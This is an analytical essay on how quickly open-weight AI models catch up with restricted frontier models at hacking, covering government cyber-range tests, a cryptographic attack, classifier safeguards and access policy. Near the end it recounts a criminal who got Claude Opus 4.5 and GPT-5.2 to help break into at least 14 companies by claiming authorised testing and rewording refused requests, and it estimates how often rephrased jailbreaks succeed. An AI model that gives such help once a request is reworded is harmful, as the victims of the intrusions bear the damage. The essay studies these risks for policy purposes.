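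To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money spent running it, someone would have to give an older model the same budget on the same code. Anthropic's regular test on about 1,000 open-source projects comes fairly close, because each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes on the two lowest steps of the severity scale, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, so if both models used similar numbers of tokens, Opus 4.6 produced about twice as many of these crashes per dollar. That lead would shrink with a larger budget, since repeated runs would find many of the same crashes again. Only Mythos Preview had reached the top step.

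## Restricted models and how long their abilities stay scarce

Few people could use Mythos Preview to write exploits, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. In June 2026 the company instead released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two have the same weights but differ greatly in how much hacking help users can get.

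### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their classifiers, programs that detect particular topics. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, when a classifier detects security work in one of the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. A customer who asks Fable 5 for an exploit therefore gets roughly the help Opus 4.8 can give. In exploit development, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 and modestly above Mythos Preview.

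Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 don't get this substitute by default. That is probably why Fable 5 scored zero in the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues. Their software would have received only refusals, while app users would have received answers from Opus 4.8.

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse forbidden hacking requests. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests written to trick it into giving such help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every rephrased request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because similar requests tend to fail together and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic says its own security filters are extremely difficult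 but possible to break.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges, has no such barrier. AISI tested it unmodified and reported that it refused none of the hacking tasks. So for someone without special access, this free model has probably been a better hacking tool than Fable 5 since the autumn, even though Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. A user who can get round the filters on a newer closed model may still do better with that model.

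Fable 5's classifiers also screen for attempts to distil the model and for work on building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the software for large training runs. Anthropic wants to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards are weaker. The classifiers also make it hard for outsiders to use Anthropic's best public model to work out how it was built.

### What the labs have not released

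Even a test with the filters off can understate a lab's lead, because labs have stronger models than the ones they let others test. AISI noted that Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. A model can also improve under the same name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two rounds of tests.

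The lag between releases can be corrected for this:

lead in first use = lag between releases + time the lab held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it at writing exploits, came out between four and five months after the announcement, or about six months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. But Z.ai must also have had GLM-5.3 for a while before releasing it. If that was also six weeks, Z.ai had its model four to five months after Anthropic did, the same gap as between the announcement and the release. The two gaps differ only if one lab held its model back for longer than the other, and Z.ai hasn't published the date it first had GLM-5.3.

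### Zero Energy

The best evidence of a current lead over open-weight models comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the simulated network without human help in every completed run. The builders of earlier ranges had left a weak path for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that has no such path and whose design passed a security review, so a model can only get in through something the builders overlooked.

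AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
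| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 runs is much stronger evidence than the three in ten seen in many earlier range results. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20. GPT-6 Astra's rate is less certain because the count leaves out runs that did not finish. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

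The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched the safeguards off, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the lack of defenders may have mattered. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI nevertheless thinks its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The two testers used different targets, so both could be right, but the rating seems less well supported for GPT-6 Astra than Zero Energy alone would suggest.

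No open-weight model is known to have completed Zero Energy. In the newest results, from 8 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed. If AISI had corrected the setup error by then, these two faced a somewhat harder test than OpenAI's models did. AISI had not yet reported results for other labs' latest models, so it is unclear whether only OpenAI has this ability. Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027, so Kimi's failure in December would be expected even if OpenAI has no lasting advantage.

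### HAWK

Mythos Preview also produced a result in cryptography that no open-weight model is known to have matched. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that the model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or software update. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

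The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

This is an impressive result but weak evidence of a private advantage. Few people would spend $100,000 to see whether an open-weight model could do the same, so the lack of a matching result may only mean that nobody has tried. Nobody can now run a clean test on HAWK, because the attack is public and later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. The researcher's share of the work is also hard to separate from the model's. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits within weeks of the announcement, so a similar discovery may already be possible with an open-weight model.

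### Findings that outsiders can't check

Anthropic could publish the attack on HAWK because nobody was using it yet. Martin reports that US agencies later warned publicly of new weaknesses that AI companies had found in some of the cryptography people already rely on. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

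In their joint statement of 5 December, the two labs said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause. Three days later Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, so independent cryptographers can't use it to look for the same weaknesses.

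These precautions are reasonable, but they distort the public evidence, which may therefore understate the labs' abilities. A lab can safely publish an attack on an unused or already repaired system, but it has to withhold attacks on systems that people depend on, which would reveal the most about how far ahead it is.

A responsible lab would withhold a working attack on a widely used system whether or not a freely downloadable model could also have found it. Withholding is about equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the odds that the lab has a large lead.

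Because the labs had told the US government about the weaknesses, CAISI could privately test whether an open-weight model, given the same systems and budget, would find the same attacks. Publishing a success might encourage attackers to try, but even without publication, officials would learn whether restricting the findings was protecting anything. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside a few labs or one country.

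### How the forecasts turned out

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, reportedly expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. OpenAI came close in about three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" and had done better on a range of CTF tasks. But that comparison used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and the finished model kept a lead for longer.

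Open-weight models took longer than OpenAI but still beat the forecast.

| Forecast | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Graham, April: rivals match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | GPT-5.5 came close in April, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched its exploits in August |
| Cheng and colleagues, May: models at this level widely available in 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 | GLM-5.3 in August, judged by exploits alone |
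| NCSC, cited in December: open-weight models reach the current closed frontier | 2027 | Not yet known |

The table makes the forecast by Anthropic's staff look slightly worse than it was. A model that writes nearly as many exploits in a benchmark may still be worse at finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, and no comparison as thorough as Anthropic's April work exists for GLM-5.3. If the standard includes finding such flaws, one could argue that open-weight models had not clearly met it by the end of the year. Even by that standard, the forecast still looks too long for closed rivals.

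Vaguer forecasts did better, mostly because they were harder to get wrong. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported AISI's view in June that open models could "soon" have abilities like those of Mythos. GLM-5.3 arrived about two months later, but almost any date in the following year would have counted as "soon".

The specific forecasts may have been too long because progress sped up. Lyptus Research estimates that open-weight models trail by about one doubling time. AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Someone still using the older figure would have expected the same gap in ability to last 70% longer.

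The NCSC's forecast for 2027, which AISI cited in its report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, looks cautious. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so open-weight models would match it between March and June if they lagged by the measured four to seven months. The forecast would be wrong only if they took more than 13 months to catch up, nearly twice the longest measured lag, or if developers stopped releasing open-weight models.

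### Whether access limits are worth having

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued against restricting AI models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this as an admission that nobody could keep AI's hacking abilities from criminals any longer. He expected that everyone would soon have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, so he argued that governments should spend less effort on filters and export bans and more on securing their own systems and those of companies.

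Uren was right about the direction, but he wrote in June, before any open-weight model had matched even Mythos Preview. His main example was Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Running a comparable model on a desktop computer is also some way off. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, those weights would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop has. Most attackers would have to rent servers from companies that could watch for abuse.

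The opposing view is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. By Aspen Digital's count, maintainers had patched 75 of an estimated 530 serious flaws within 45 days of Project Glasswing's launch. At that pace, they would have fixed about 220, or two-fifths, by mid-August, around the time GLM-5.3 appeared. They would not have finished until February 2027.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with restriction working. But attacks can take months to come to light, GLM-5.3 had been available for only a few weeks, and attackers may have had little use for the new abilities.

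According to Epoch AI, critics reply that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on many tests and that its public launch caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI launched it with safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe that summer is poor evidence about what would have happened without them.

A published fix can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox showed. Once a capable open-weight model is available, attackers can use it to try to turn each new patch into an exploit before users install the fix. Months of restricted access therefore help most when maintainers can get fixes onto people's machines during that time.

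Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, worries that defenders will lose such races. He argues that they can't yet let AI act as freely as attackers can, and he expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Access rules can make this worse when they shut out defenders. According to Martin, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, anyone in the world could download a model that did about as well as Mythos on AISI's new ranges.

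The measured lag supports temporarily restricting models with the newest abilities. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview kept its exploit-writing skill out of public weights for at least four months, and OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra may do the same until spring. Restricting a model achieves much less when models with public weights already have the same abilities. Uren's argument is strongest in that case, and a government that kept such restrictions for years would mostly inconvenience the people who obey them.

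### What attackers choose

Uren describes a 2026 case with unusually detailed evidence of which models a criminal used. The evidence comes from a report by OALABS Research, which obtained a copy of the hacker's working files. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He was not very skilled. He had edited his résumé on the same hacked computer from which he launched the attacks, which revealed his name and home city, Addis Ababa.

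His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the rest, from researching exposed services to writing exploit code and collecting data. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. With a refusal rate below 1%, he had no reason to go to the trouble of running an open-weight model himself.

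Both models dated from late 2025, months before Mythos Preview, and were good enough for his purposes. Uren thinks the man could have automated the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible for attacks that rely on known weaknesses and careless configuration. Basic methods also worked for much stronger models. Martin reported that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, most got in by simple means such as reusing exposed login details.

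One careless hacker's case can't show what most attackers prefer, and better-documented cases would also be a biased sample. AI companies can see and report misuse of their own services, but they get no logs from a criminal who runs downloaded weights on a private server. Their threat reports will therefore tend to make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are.

Stricter filters should push attackers towards open-weight models. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 hardly resisted the man in Addis Ababa, but someone who tries the same story on GPT-6 Astra will probably get many more refusals. Intelligence services and other attackers who need new exploits for well-defended targets have the most to gain from a restricted model, but they are also the most likely to have their own exploits already.
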